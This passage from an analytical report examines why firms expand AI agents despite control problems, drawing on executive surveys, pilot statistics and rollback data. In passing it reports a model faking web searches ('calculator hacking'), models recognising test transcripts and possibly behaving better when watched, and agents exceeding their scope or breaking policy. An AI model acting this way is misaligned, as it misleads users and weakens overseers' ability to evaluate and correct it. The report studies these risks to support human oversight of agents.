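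Savings are not always easy to see, though. ISACA (2026), the association whose members filled in the auditors' survey, polled more than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security and related fields about AI in general. Only 22 per cent said its returns had met or exceeded their expectations, and another 22 per cent did not know what the returns were. Rubrik, which sells software for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders. According to IT Brief UK, over 80 per cent of them said the manual oversight agents needed outweighed the efficiency they delivered. Such answers help Rubrik sell its software, but if they are even roughly right, many firms are expanding agents for some reason other than visible savings.

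### Boards and chief executives

One possible reason is pressure from above. Four surveys are relevant. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) compares the views of chief executives and directors, while BCG's *AI Radar* (2026) covers spending plans. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) presents a Harris Poll, and Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) announces a study of firms that already run agents. In the table, questions in quotation marks use the publisher's wording, and the rest are paraphrased.

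| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor | Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, boards | 351 CEOs (and 274 directors), revenue of $100m or more, March 2026 | BCG, which sells advice on AI | "My board is rushing AI transformation" | 61% of CEOs |
| Dataiku | 900 CEOs in eight countries, revenue above $500m, February–March 2026 | Dataiku, which sells AI software | The board is actively pressing for measurable results from AI | 62% |
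| BCG, *AI Radar* | 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 CEOs | BCG | We will invest as much or more even if AI does not pay off in the next year | 94% of CEOs |
| Economist Enterprise | 804 senior executives in nine countries, revenue of $500m or more, December 2025–January 2026 | Rubrik | We deploy agents faster than security teams can evaluate or govern them | 90% |

Chief executives who call their boards hasty may be right, or they may be slow themselves. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out that the survey can't settle this because it records only a gap in perception. BCG also suggests that directors who know less about AI are more impatient, but its chart on this point covers directors who were "uncertain" of their own knowledge, just 2 per cent of the 274, or five or six people. The figures on pay and evaluation are more useful. Chief executives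 thought that 35 per cent of their performance review depended on returns from AI, while directors put it at 27 per cent, so chief executives may feel more pressure than their boards mean to apply.

Dataiku's poll comes closest to describing premature scaling. The share of chief executives confident about deploying agents at scale fell from 41 to 31 per cent in a year, yet 83 per cent planned to have agents in full production during 2026, so many must have been planning deployments they weren't confident about. But low confidence isn't in itself evidence of a control problem, and the poll's announcement is careless in places, giving the worldwide share who feel board pressure as both 62 and 67 per cent. The poll also shows signs of restraint, as 65 per cent worried more about investing too much than too little, and 51 per cent had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation.

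The willingness of 94 per cent of chief executives to keep investing in AI after a year without a return is weak evidence of escalation. One year is a short time in which to judge a new technology, and the question was about AI spending in general. Asking what result would make them stop would have been a better test. BCG also describes about 70 per cent of the same chief executives as investing only when they see evident value and low risk, which is hard to reconcile with their willingness to continue without a return.

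Economist Enterprise blames competitive pressure for the 90 per cent of respondents who are adopting agents faster than their security teams can keep up, but its announcement gives no figure for that cause. The survey included only respondents already using agents, so it excluded firms that had held back. CIO Dive reports that IBM also found AI adoption outpacing governance, at 77 per cent of the organisations whose technology chiefs it surveyed, and that those chiefs expected to have 38 per cent more agents by the next year.

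### Orders to use AI

Some executives pass the pressure on to staff as usage targets. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese medical-device company that gave its staff an internal AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8 per cent tried it in the first month. The company then ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a fine of 200 yuan for repeated failure.

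Many more people tried the assistant, but they also submitted queries just to meet the quota. Of users, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries, and 31 per cent of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work. In July headquarters halved the target after branches complained about the burden. Branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them. The lower target cut queries by about 30 per cent, with repeated or off-task queries making up some 90 per cent of the fall, and sales staff sold 7 per cent more.

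The assistant answered questions and took no actions, so the study provides no direct evidence about control. But it shows how a mandate can make the evidence a firm would use to decide whether to expand unreliable. Before July, the usage figures would have suggested strong demand. Headquarters lowered the target based on complaints alone, without first looking at the queries.

Amazon had a similar problem with an internal ranking of AI use, which employees climbed by running its AI tool on trivial tasks, according to Fortune (2026). heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon stopped the ranking, and that Uber had already used up its AI budget for 2026. Other employers were also rethinking their incentives by July as costs became a concern, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). Firms can evidently abandon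 an AI target, but the reported reasons were wasted effort and money, and a control problem may not create a visible expense.

The software company that He and colleagues studied set a target for output instead. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that has been accepted into the product. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The changes also got larger, so developers had not just cut their work into smaller pieces.

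The order itself seems to have had little direct effect. He and colleagues found that output rose by roughly 10 per cent after the announcement, once they had allowed for who was using AI. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By comparing AI users with their coworkers in the same month, the researchers attribute an increase of about one and a half times to AI. The rest of the increase happened across the whole company at once, and they can't tell how much of it came from AI.

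Everyone received the order on the same day, so there was no group without a mandate to compare them with. The order may still have persuaded developers to start, since most took up Claude Code in the following months. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, and the gains in its older code were small, so other firms that announce the same target would probably see smaller gains.

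Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers sometimes undo a faulty change with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, but all pull requests rose by 1.8 times, so the share of reverts did not rise. This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the company still had control of its agents, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it.

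People reviewed code less closely as the number of pull requests tripled and the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that automated reviewers covered rose from 19 to 84 per cent, and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. Whether this was premature scaling depends on how many serious faults the automated reviewers catch, which the study did not measure and the count of merged pull requests does not show.

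Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on code in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on other code. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes made without AI, so the decline there was in how closely they reviewed code rather than how much of it they reviewed.

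### Rivals, suppliers and the race to scale

Firms also expand because they think their competitors will. In Dataiku's poll, 56 per cent of chief executives said competitors had stronger AI strategies than their own. BCG found that Western chief executives were more likely than those in the East to say their companies invested to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure. The companies that publish these surveys add to the pressure. BCG warns firms that do not put AI among their top three priorities that an "AI-first competitor" may take their market share, and it sells advice on avoiding this.

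Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, provide some evidence on whether startups benefit from scaling early. They define scaling as committing resources to carry out the core business idea and win more customers. Companies don't announce when they begin scaling, so Lee and Kim used the date each startup first advertised for a manager or a salesperson. Their data covered 6.3 million job advertisements from more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010.

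Startups that began scaling within six to twelve months of their founding were 20 to 40 per cent more likely to fail than slower ones, according to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton. These figures are relative, so if 30 in every 100 slower startups failed, 36 to 42 in every 100 early scalers would. The early scalers were no more likely to reach a sale or a stock-market listing. Scaling early lowers the risk that a rival copies the idea but raises the risk of committing to a bad one, and Lee and Kim conclude that the second risk outweighs the first. Early scalers were also less likely to run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. The pattern was strongest among platform companies, according to the Strategic Management Society, although people usually cite those companies as a reason to scale quickly.

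This is a correlation, and weaker founders may have hired sooner. Impatient investors may also have pushed some startups to hire early. Norbäck, Persson and Tåg (2022), in *Risky Business*, use a theoretical model to argue that startups with venture capital choose riskier ways to scale than independent ones. An investor with fifty startups can afford many failures if a few succeed hugely, so a higher failure rate doesn't necessarily mean the investor chose badly. Lee and Kim's finding on sales and listings counts against that defence, but it only covers whether a startup was sold or listed, and a few very large successes could still pay for the rest.

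The comparison with agents is even looser. A startup that scales too early can go bankrupt, but a large firm can survive a bad agent. Startups also add salaries as they scale, while a firm that expands an agent may be cutting them. The point about testing carries over best. A firm that expands its agent before finding out which version works gives up the chance to learn when learning costs least, and the agent is no safer if rivals are also rushing.

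### Will the next model fix it?

Managers can answer almost any bad result by saying the next model will do better. In older IT projects, they had to argue that their own team would do better, as EuroBank's experts did. Agents can improve without any effort from the firm, through better models developed elsewhere. Models have improved quickly, so the managers' argument is often a reasonable forecast.

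The prospect of a better model is a poor reason to expand now, however. Suppose the refund shop knew that a model due in six months would cut the monthly chance of a $5m incident from 5 to 1 per cent. The agent would then earn $150,000 a month on average instead of losing $50,000. By waiting for the new model, the shop would avoid an average loss of $300,000. Expanding early makes sense only if the shop would gain something else, such as customers who would otherwise go to a rival for good.

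Managers also have to revise their forecasts as evidence comes in. A manager might think there is an 80 per cent chance that better models can fix the agent's fault and, if they can, that each release has an even chance of doing so. The next release then has a 40 per cent chance of working. If it fails, the manager should lower the estimate to 33 per cent, then to 25 after a second failure and 17 after a third. A manager who still says 40 per cent after three failures is ignoring the evidence in a way that lets no result count against the agent.

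To tell the difference, a firm would have to run each new model on the same kind of cases, with the same permissions, and count the breaches. It should write down beforehand what rate would justify expansion. Because faults are rare, the test needs many cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from four bad refunds per thousand to two, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the shop would need about 12,000 cases for each model. The total number of mistakes matters as well as the rate, since an agent that halves its error rate while handling three times as many refunds will make 50 per cent more mistakes.

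He and colleagues looked for gains from new models at their software company. After each of three releases between September 2025 and February 2026, AI users did not increase their output significantly more than non-users did. The estimates are imprecise because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and they can't detect improvements that reached everyone at once. The study also measured output, not control, so a firm would have to test separately whether a new model makes its agent follow instructions more reliably.

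Some control problems have little to do with the model. Two-thirds of the organisations in Economist Enterprise's survey lacked full visibility into their agents. A better model might make fewer mistakes, but those firms would still need logs to see the remaining ones, and would still need to remove any permissions their agents should never have had.

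## Why can an agent pass its pilot and fail in production?

Managers who want to expand an agent often point to a successful pilot. Suppose the refund shop has installed its engineers' fix and run the agent on 300 requests without a serious failure, such as paying a large sum to a fraudster. It now plans to give the agent 50,000 requests a month. The pilot was too small to reveal rare failures, and the customers, the supervision and even the underlying model may be different at the higher volume.

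### What 300 clean runs show

If an agent fails seriously on a fraction p of its runs, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and less when p is higher. So after 300 clean runs, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious failure is no higher than about 1 per cent. For any large number of clean runs n, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement in drug safety.

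At 50,000 runs a month, a 1 per cent rate would mean 500 serious failures a month. That is the highest rate consistent with the pilot's results, and the true rate could be far lower, but even a much lower rate can cause trouble at that volume.

| True rate of serious failure | Chance that 300 pilot runs are all clean | Expected failures in 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 50 |
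| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 0.5 |

An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has about a three in four chance of completing a 300-run pilot without a failure. At 50,000 runs a month in production, the same agent will fail about 50 times a month.

If the shop will accept no more than one serious failure in 10,000 runs, it needs 3 ÷ 0.0001, or 30,000, clean runs to show that the agent meets that standard. A single failure would raise the number to about 47,000. A clerk who spent two minutes checking each run would need 1,000 hours, or about six months, to check 30,000. Even an agent that failed a third as often as the shop allows would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure. Few firms will run a pilot that large, so they can't rely on one to rule out rare and expensive failures. Limits like the one the shop's engineers built into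 the payment system may be better value, because they reduce the damage whatever the failure rate.

The rule also assumes that every failure gets noticed. If the shop's reviewers catch only half of them, the true failure rate could be as high as 2 per cent even after 300 runs with no reported failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, how many patients it covered and for how long. The shop should ask the same about its pilot, since a fraudulent refund may not be discovered for weeks.

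*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the same point about AI models. Tests can miss failures simply because a model in use answers many more queries, even if they are of the same kind. The paper proposes forecasting the risk from a much smaller test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains how such a forecast can work even when nothing goes wrong in the test. Researchers score how close each test input came to causing a failure, then use the highest scores to estimate the worst cases in real use. This could save the shop many of its 30,000 runs. But the forecast will tend to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked.

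### Easier cases and closer attention

A firm has good reasons to start an agent on simple requests, but the results are then little evidence of how it will handle difficult ones. Suppose four-fifths of the shop's requests are simple, and the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 of them and 1 in 20 of the rest. A pilot with only simple requests would have a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. The same agent would fail on about 1.1 per cent of requests in production, or 540 a month.

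Tasks within one job can vary widely in difficulty. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave AI models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. An easy task was to count the refunds in one month. A harder one was to work out why the parts in an order were incompatible and find the cheapest fix. Several models searched for a brand as "Vortex Labs" when the shop's database had it as "VortexLabs", found nothing, and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the brand's cards. A pilot whose data had no such mismatches would not have exposed this mistake.

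Even the best model failed about 40 per cent of the tasks. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably fail far fewer, so the kinds of mistake matter more now than the rate. One of the stronger models missed a refund request that belonged with the returns, because the customer mentioned only in passing that the package had arrived.

People also supervise a pilot more closely than a production system. If an agent gets 1 refund in 50 wrong, and a clerk who checks every refund catches 95 per cent of the mistakes, only 1 refund in 1,000 reaches customers with a mistake. At 50,000 refunds a month, removing the clerk would raise the number of mistakes reaching customers from 50 to 1,000.

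Keeping the same level of checking for 50,000 refunds a month, at two minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours, or the work of ten full-time clerks. The shop will probably check a sample instead. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, a random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, one of the month's 50 failures. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second AI model rate its confidence in each answer, then send the low-rated answers and a random sample of the rest to experts. This catches more mistakes than random checking alone only if the second model tends to give wrong answers lower ratings.

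### Customers, permissions and models change

The users in a pilot are often staff. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 52 per cent of agents mainly served the firm's own employees, who have little reason to cheat the agent, while customers may have more. Amla's story of the refund agent began with one customer who talked it into breaking policy. At a shop with 50,000 requests a month, a customer who finds a trick that works can share it, turning one failure into hundreds. The rule of three doesn't account for such linked failures because it treats each run as independent.

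Wider permissions make each mistake more costly. If the shop raises the agent's refund limit from $50 to $500, the same number of mistakes can cost ten times as much, and the agent becomes a more attractive target for fraud. A pilot at the old limit can't show how the agent will perform at the new one, so a careful firm widens permissions in stages and retests the agent at each stage.

Some firms may be getting more careful about letting agents change live systems without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology outlet VentureBeat. In July, 75 per cent of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were building towards it within a year. In August, the figure was still 56 per cent. The fall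 is so large for one month that a different mix of respondents may explain part of it.

The model itself can change too. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent because the agent's developers have adjusted its instructions and tests to suit the old one. Some teams have had to keep old models running alongside new ones. In November 2026, IT leaders interviewed for *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) advised retesting agents after a model change. Under the rule of three, the count of clean runs should then restart at zero, since 30,000 clean runs with the old model are only weak evidence about its replacement.

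A new model can also fail in a way nobody thought to test for. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer. OpenAI's researchers later called this "calculator hacking".

### How well can tests predict production?

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's forecasts with what its models did after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They used the rate of bad replies as a forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases.

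OpenAI also tests new models on a set of difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half after a release, these prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it correctly 92 per cent of the time. Difficult prompts can still show how bad a failure might be, but they are a poor guide to how often it will happen.

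Forecasts from the replays could also be far off. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the replays were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better at predicting the rates that changed, which are the ones a firm most needs to know about.

Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mostly to differences between the test system and the one that served customers, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A firm could make the same kind of error by running its pilot on a copy of its payment system that differs slightly from the real one. But OpenAI's result comes from chat conversations between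 closely related models, and customers who can get money out of an agent may change their behaviour more.

Tests can also differ from real use in ways a model can detect. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of the real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. This is a smaller problem for a pilot with real customers, because their requests look like ordinary use.

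Agents are harder to test by replay because their actions change things. An agent that can send real refunds during a test could cause the losses the test was meant to prevent. To test OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, the researchers had another model imitate the replies of the tools Codex called. When the imitator had access to the original code and records of past tool calls, a third model could hardly tell the imitation from the real thing.

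The refund shop could try a simpler version by running last month's 50,000 requests through a new model with payments switched off, then comparing the refunds the model proposes with the ones the shop paid. If it found no serious failures, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the serious failure rate at 6 in 100,000 for requests like last month's. Someone would still have to judge the cases where the refunds differ, and the past customers can't reply to the new agent. The test would also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million.

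### What teams in production do

Many teams whose agents reach production keep tight limits on them after launch, so they seem to know that a pilot proves little. Pan and colleagues collected 306 valid survey responses and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the systems in pilot or production, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, 47 per cent took fewer than five, and 74 per cent had people check their results. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a sequence of tasks its developers had set in advance, and six teams didn't let their agents change anything.

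These teams also learn much from real use. Three-quarters of those interviewed had no fixed set of test cases with known answers, and relied on comparing versions with users, on feedback and on monitoring. This can work when a person sees every result, but it would be much riskier for a firm that used the same method without human review.

The percentages are imprecise because few people answered each question. Respondents could skip any of them, and the 68 per cent comes from 60 answers and the 74 per cent from 31. Sampling error alone gives the first figure a range of about 56 to 80 per cent. Pan and colleagues also recruited through events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and their own professional networks, so their respondents probably know more about building agents than most. The researchers say their results do not estimate how common each practice is.

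The main findings also leave out agents that were retired or never got beyond a prototype. The interviewers had a question about abandoned projects, but all 20 systems they studied were running. The study therefore shows restraint among teams that reached a pilot or production, but it can't show that restraint got them there. If 68 per cent of abandoned agents had also worked under a ten-step limit, the limit would have made no difference. When Pan and colleagues added the prototypes and research systems back in, agents took more steps on their own. Teams may tighten the limits before launch, or those with looser limits may never launch.

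### Do 95 per cent of pilots fail?

Other studies have tried to count failed projects. The most famous figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for AI agents. According to its summary, 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The podcaster Wiblin (2026) traces how a Fortune article turned this into a claim that 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots were failing, and how that claim spread around the world before the public could easily read the report.

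The figure comes from a chart about task-specific AI tools. In it, 60 per cent of organisations had investigated such a tool, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had successfully put one to use. Four-fifths of the organisations had never run a pilot that could fail, and a quarter of those that had run one succeeded. The report is inconsistent about the 5 per cent, describing it in different places as a share of organisations, of pilots and of tools.

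The report also set a high standard for success. Users or executives had to say that the tool had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money would not count, so the chart does not show "no return." The methods section defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and sets the check on returns at six months. Challapally and colleagues admit that six months may be too short for complex systems.

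The sample was also small. The report draws on interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 leaders at four conferences and a review of public announcements, and describes the chart's figures as "directionally accurate based on individual interviews". If the 5 per cent means three of the 52 organisations, the true share could be from about 1 to 16 per cent. If three of ten pilots succeeded, the true success rate could be from 7 to 65 per cent. The report also says that about 67 per cent of projects with an outside partner reached deployment, compared with 33 per cent of tools built in-house. Those rates are hard to reconcile with an overall success rate of only a quarter.

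Challapally and colleagues also recommend tools with memory and the ability to learn, and name NANDA among the projects that will provide them. Werbach, a critic quoted in Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), called on the project to release its data or retract the report. Wiblin's main corrections are right, but he goes too far in saying that a quarter of custom tools quickly turned a profit, because a gain in productivity was enough to count. He also plays down concern about the quality of the AI's output, which the report ranked second among barriers, after reluctance to adopt new tools.

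The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) takes its figure from a Deloitte poll of more than 3,000 executives. The poll supports that headline only if the executives reported how many pilots their firms had run and how many had reached production. A firm that launched one of its ten pilots would count as a success in a tally of firms, even though only 10 per cent of its pilots reached production.

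Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, explains more clearly what it counted. In late 2025 it surveyed 782 leaders of IT infrastructure and operations, the departments that keep a firm's computer systems running. They said that 28 per cent of their AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, while 20 per cent failed outright. The other 52 per cent did neither, so it would be accurate to report either that 72 per cent fell short or that 80 per cent didn't fail. Some 77 per cent of the leaders reported at least one success and 57 per cent at least one failure, so at least a third reported both.

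Gartner's respondents often saw failures in agents that managed workflows and in software meant to repair systems automatically. They blamed many failures on expecting too much too soon. Gartner judged success by financial returns, so an agent that exceeded its permissions could still count as a success if it saved money. *The GenAI Divide* has the same limitation. Neither source can show how often pilots ended because of a control problem rather than, for example, lack of use, or how often agents with control problems went into production anyway.

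### When stopping at the pilot makes sense

In the failure figures, every pilot that goes no further also counts as a loss. *The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide" report is misleading*, a software vendor's blog post on arnon.dk, objects that a two-week experiment with a new database would be a failure by that standard. The vendor has an interest in AI looking successful, but the objection is sound, because a pilot is worth paying for when the firm can stop afterwards.

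Suppose a firm runs twelve pilots at $0.1m each. Three of the agents would each earn $2m if expanded, and the other nine would each lose $1m. If the firm expands all twelve, it loses $3m on the agents and $1.2m on the pilots. If it uses the pilots to identify the three profitable agents and expands only those, it makes $4.8m after paying for the pilots. That is $9m better than expanding all twelve, even though 75 per cent of the pilots would count as failures.

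That sum depends on the pilots identifying the right agents. A small pilot can catch common problems, such as an agent that saves no time or breaks policy every day. It is likely to miss a disastrous failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, so a firm that stops only the agents with visible faults may still expand a dangerous one. The refund shop had a different reason not to expand before the fix. Its agent made money at pilot scale but would have lost money at a larger scale. Counting that pilot as stalled would penalise the shop for choosing its best option.

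A pilot can also stall for bad reasons. Staff may refuse to use a good agent, or the pilot may run on for months because nobody is responsible for deciding what happens to it. In the second case the firm keeps paying and learns nothing more, and a pilot with a control problem could continue without anyone choosing to escalate. To tell a decision from a stall, one would need to know who decided, what evidence they used and what result would have changed their mind, and the surveys don't collect this information.

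Ending a pilot may not end the use of AI. Challapally and colleagues report that staff at over 90 per cent of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 per cent of companies had bought a subscription. The sample has the weaknesses already described, but the problem is plausible. If the shop closed its pilot and its clerks began pasting customers' complaints into their own chatbot accounts, it could no longer monitor how AI was being used.

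## Do surveys show that firms stop agents with control problems?

Withdrawing an agent from live use is clearer evidence of a decision to stop than a pilot that ends quietly. Several surveys in 2026 asked firms whether they had withdrawn agents or how they responded when agents misbehaved. The most widely reported result is that about three-quarters of large firms with live customer agents have withdrawn at least one.

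To find out whether firms escalate, one would need a different figure, the stop rate, which is the share of agents with a known control problem that firms stop or narrow within a set time. Suppose a retail group finds control problems in ten of its agents over a year. Within 30 days of each discovery, it shuts down two agents, removes permissions from three, repairs and retests one, and leaves four running as before. Its stop rate at 30 days is 50 per cent. The repaired agent should be counted separately, because continuing with a working fix is reasonable. The group may be escalating with the four unchanged agents, most obviously if it gives any of them more customers.

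A sensible firm may not stop every faulty agent. The refund shop was right to keep its agent at pilot scale despite a few bad refunds, because the agent still made money at that size. To calculate the stop rate, a researcher would need a list of faulty agents, with what the firm did about each one and when, but surveys usually ask one person per firm whether something has ever happened there.

### Three-quarters of firms have withdrawn an agent

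The three-quarters figure comes from Sinch, a company that sells communications infrastructure. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of firms that had put a customer agent into production had rolled one back or shut one down because of a "governance failure". According to Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026), an outside panel recruited the 2,527 respondents in January 2026. All were directors or more senior executives responsible for AI in customer communications at firms with at least 1,000 employees.

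The 74 per cent covers only firms with agents in production. Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) puts these at 62 per cent of the sample, or about 1,570 firms. About 1,160 of them would have withdrawn an agent, which is 46 per cent of all firms surveyed. Sinch also screened out organisations that neither used AI in customer communications nor planned to, so the results would miss any firm that had tried an agent, shut it down and given up on the idea.

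Respondents also gave the reason for the withdrawal. The last column of the table shows each reason's share, recalculated among the firms that had withdrawn an agent.

| Answer | Share of firms asked | Share of firms that withdrew an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, because of a leak of personal data | 30.7% | 41% |
| Yes, because of false statements or risk to the brand | 20.8% | 28% |
| Yes, because the firm could not audit the agent | 16.8% | 23% |
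| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% | 8% |
| No | 22.8% | |
| Don't know | 3.0% | |

The four "yes" answers add up to 74 per cent, so they are shares of everyone who answered the question. Among firms that had withdrawn an agent, leaks were the reason at about 41 per cent. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* instead lists leaks as a factor behind 31 per cent of rollbacks, and Sinch makes the same mistake in writing that firms can't fully diagnose 16 per cent of rollbacks. Even the corrected figures count firms rather than rollbacks, since a firm that had withdrawn five agents still gave one reason.

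This survey is more useful than most because it gives firms' reasons for withdrawing agents. A data leak is usually a control problem, and so is an agent that its operator can't audit. Roughly one firm in six had withdrawn an agent because it couldn't establish what the agent had done.

However, a firm that stops one of its ten faulty agents counts as having rolled back. Suppose every firm has n agents with known control problems and stops each with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that a firm has stopped at least one is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table shows the value of s needed for 74 per cent of firms to have stopped at least one.

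| Faulty agents per firm | Stop rate that fits Sinch's 74% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 13% |

If each firm had ten faulty agents, firms could have left 87 per cent of them running and still produced Sinch's result of 74 per cent. The true stop rate could also be higher than 74 per cent. If a fifth of firms had never found a faulty agent, they would have answered "no" because they had nothing to stop. The 74 per cent would then all come from the 80 per cent that had found one, and if each of those had only one faulty agent, their stop rate would be about 93 per cent. Sinch's figure is therefore compatible with stop rates from about one in eight to more than nine in ten.

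The question also doesn't cover timing, so an agent that ran for a year after its first leak counts the same as one that the firm switched off that afternoon, or one that it brought back unchanged a week later. ITPro reports that 98 per cent of the firms were increasing their spending on AI. This alone isn't evidence of escalation, because a firm can withdraw one agent and spend more on safer ones.

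### Why would firms with mature guardrails withdraw more?

Among firms that called their guardrails "fully mature", 81 per cent had withdrawn an agent. Sinch thinks the most likely reason is that these firms monitor their agents better and so detect failures that others miss. Greg Carlucci, a Gartner analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive, also sees the high number of rollbacks as almost a good sign, because it shows that firms want to get their agents right.

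The idea is plausible, because a firm can't withdraw an agent over a leak it never noticed. It would explain why these firms know about more faulty agents, but it wouldn't show whether they are more willing to stop them. A firm that finds eight faulty agents and stops two has stopped more agents than a firm that finds two and stops one, but it has stopped a smaller share of those it found.

Firms with mature guardrails may also run more agents. Under the formula above, having 23 per cent more faulty agents, or roughly twelve instead of ten, raises a firm's chance of having stopped at least one from 74 to 81 per cent. Sinch found that each step up in guardrail maturity made a financial services firm twice as likely to be at the most advanced level of deployment. But financial firms as a whole had a below-average rollback rate of 69 per cent, so wider deployment doesn't always go with more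 rollbacks.

Firms rated their own guardrails, and some may have rated them too highly. Sinch's respondents were certainly optimistic on another question, where 90 per cent felt confident that they were ready for agents that talk to customers at scale. Of those confident respondents, 75 per cent had withdrawn an agent, almost exactly the average. Some firms may also have improved their guardrails after a rollback. A firm that had to shut down an agent in 2024 and then rebuilt its controls could truthfully report both mature guardrails and a past rollback.

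Rollback rates also varied more between regions than with maturity. They were 83 per cent in Asia-Pacific, 82 per cent in Latin America, 70 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 63 per cent in North America. If firms in the first two regions rated their guardrails more highly, that alone could produce some of the seven-point gap. The simplest explanation is that firms with more mature guardrails ran more agents, since a small difference in number would be enough to produce the gap, but Sinch's detection theory may also be right. Telling these two explanations apart would require knowing how many agents each firm ran and how many faults it found.

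### What firms do after an incident

Researchers would need to agree on what counts as a faulty agent before they could calculate how often firms stop one. GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026) describes a survey of 1,754 senior executives in 25 countries by EY, an accounting and consulting firm. In that survey, 99 per cent of organisations had experienced a problem or near miss with an agent, and 6 per cent were fully prepared to notice a fault, stop the agent and undo the damage. Economist Enterprise found that 98 per cent of organisations had had a disruptive incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, found that 65 per cent had had an incident in the past year. In a Harris Poll for Dataiku, 31 per cent of chief information officers (CIOs) had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers.

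Most of this spread probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked, since near misses are far more common than breaches that reach customers. But the surveys also disagree about how much harm incidents do. In the Alliance's survey of 418 IT and security professionals, nobody who answered reported an incident with no material effect on the business. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, found that 65 per cent of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or access, but only 29 per cent reported measurable effects. Token Security commissioned the Alliance's survey and Cequence Security commissioned EMA's, and both companies sell protection for agents.

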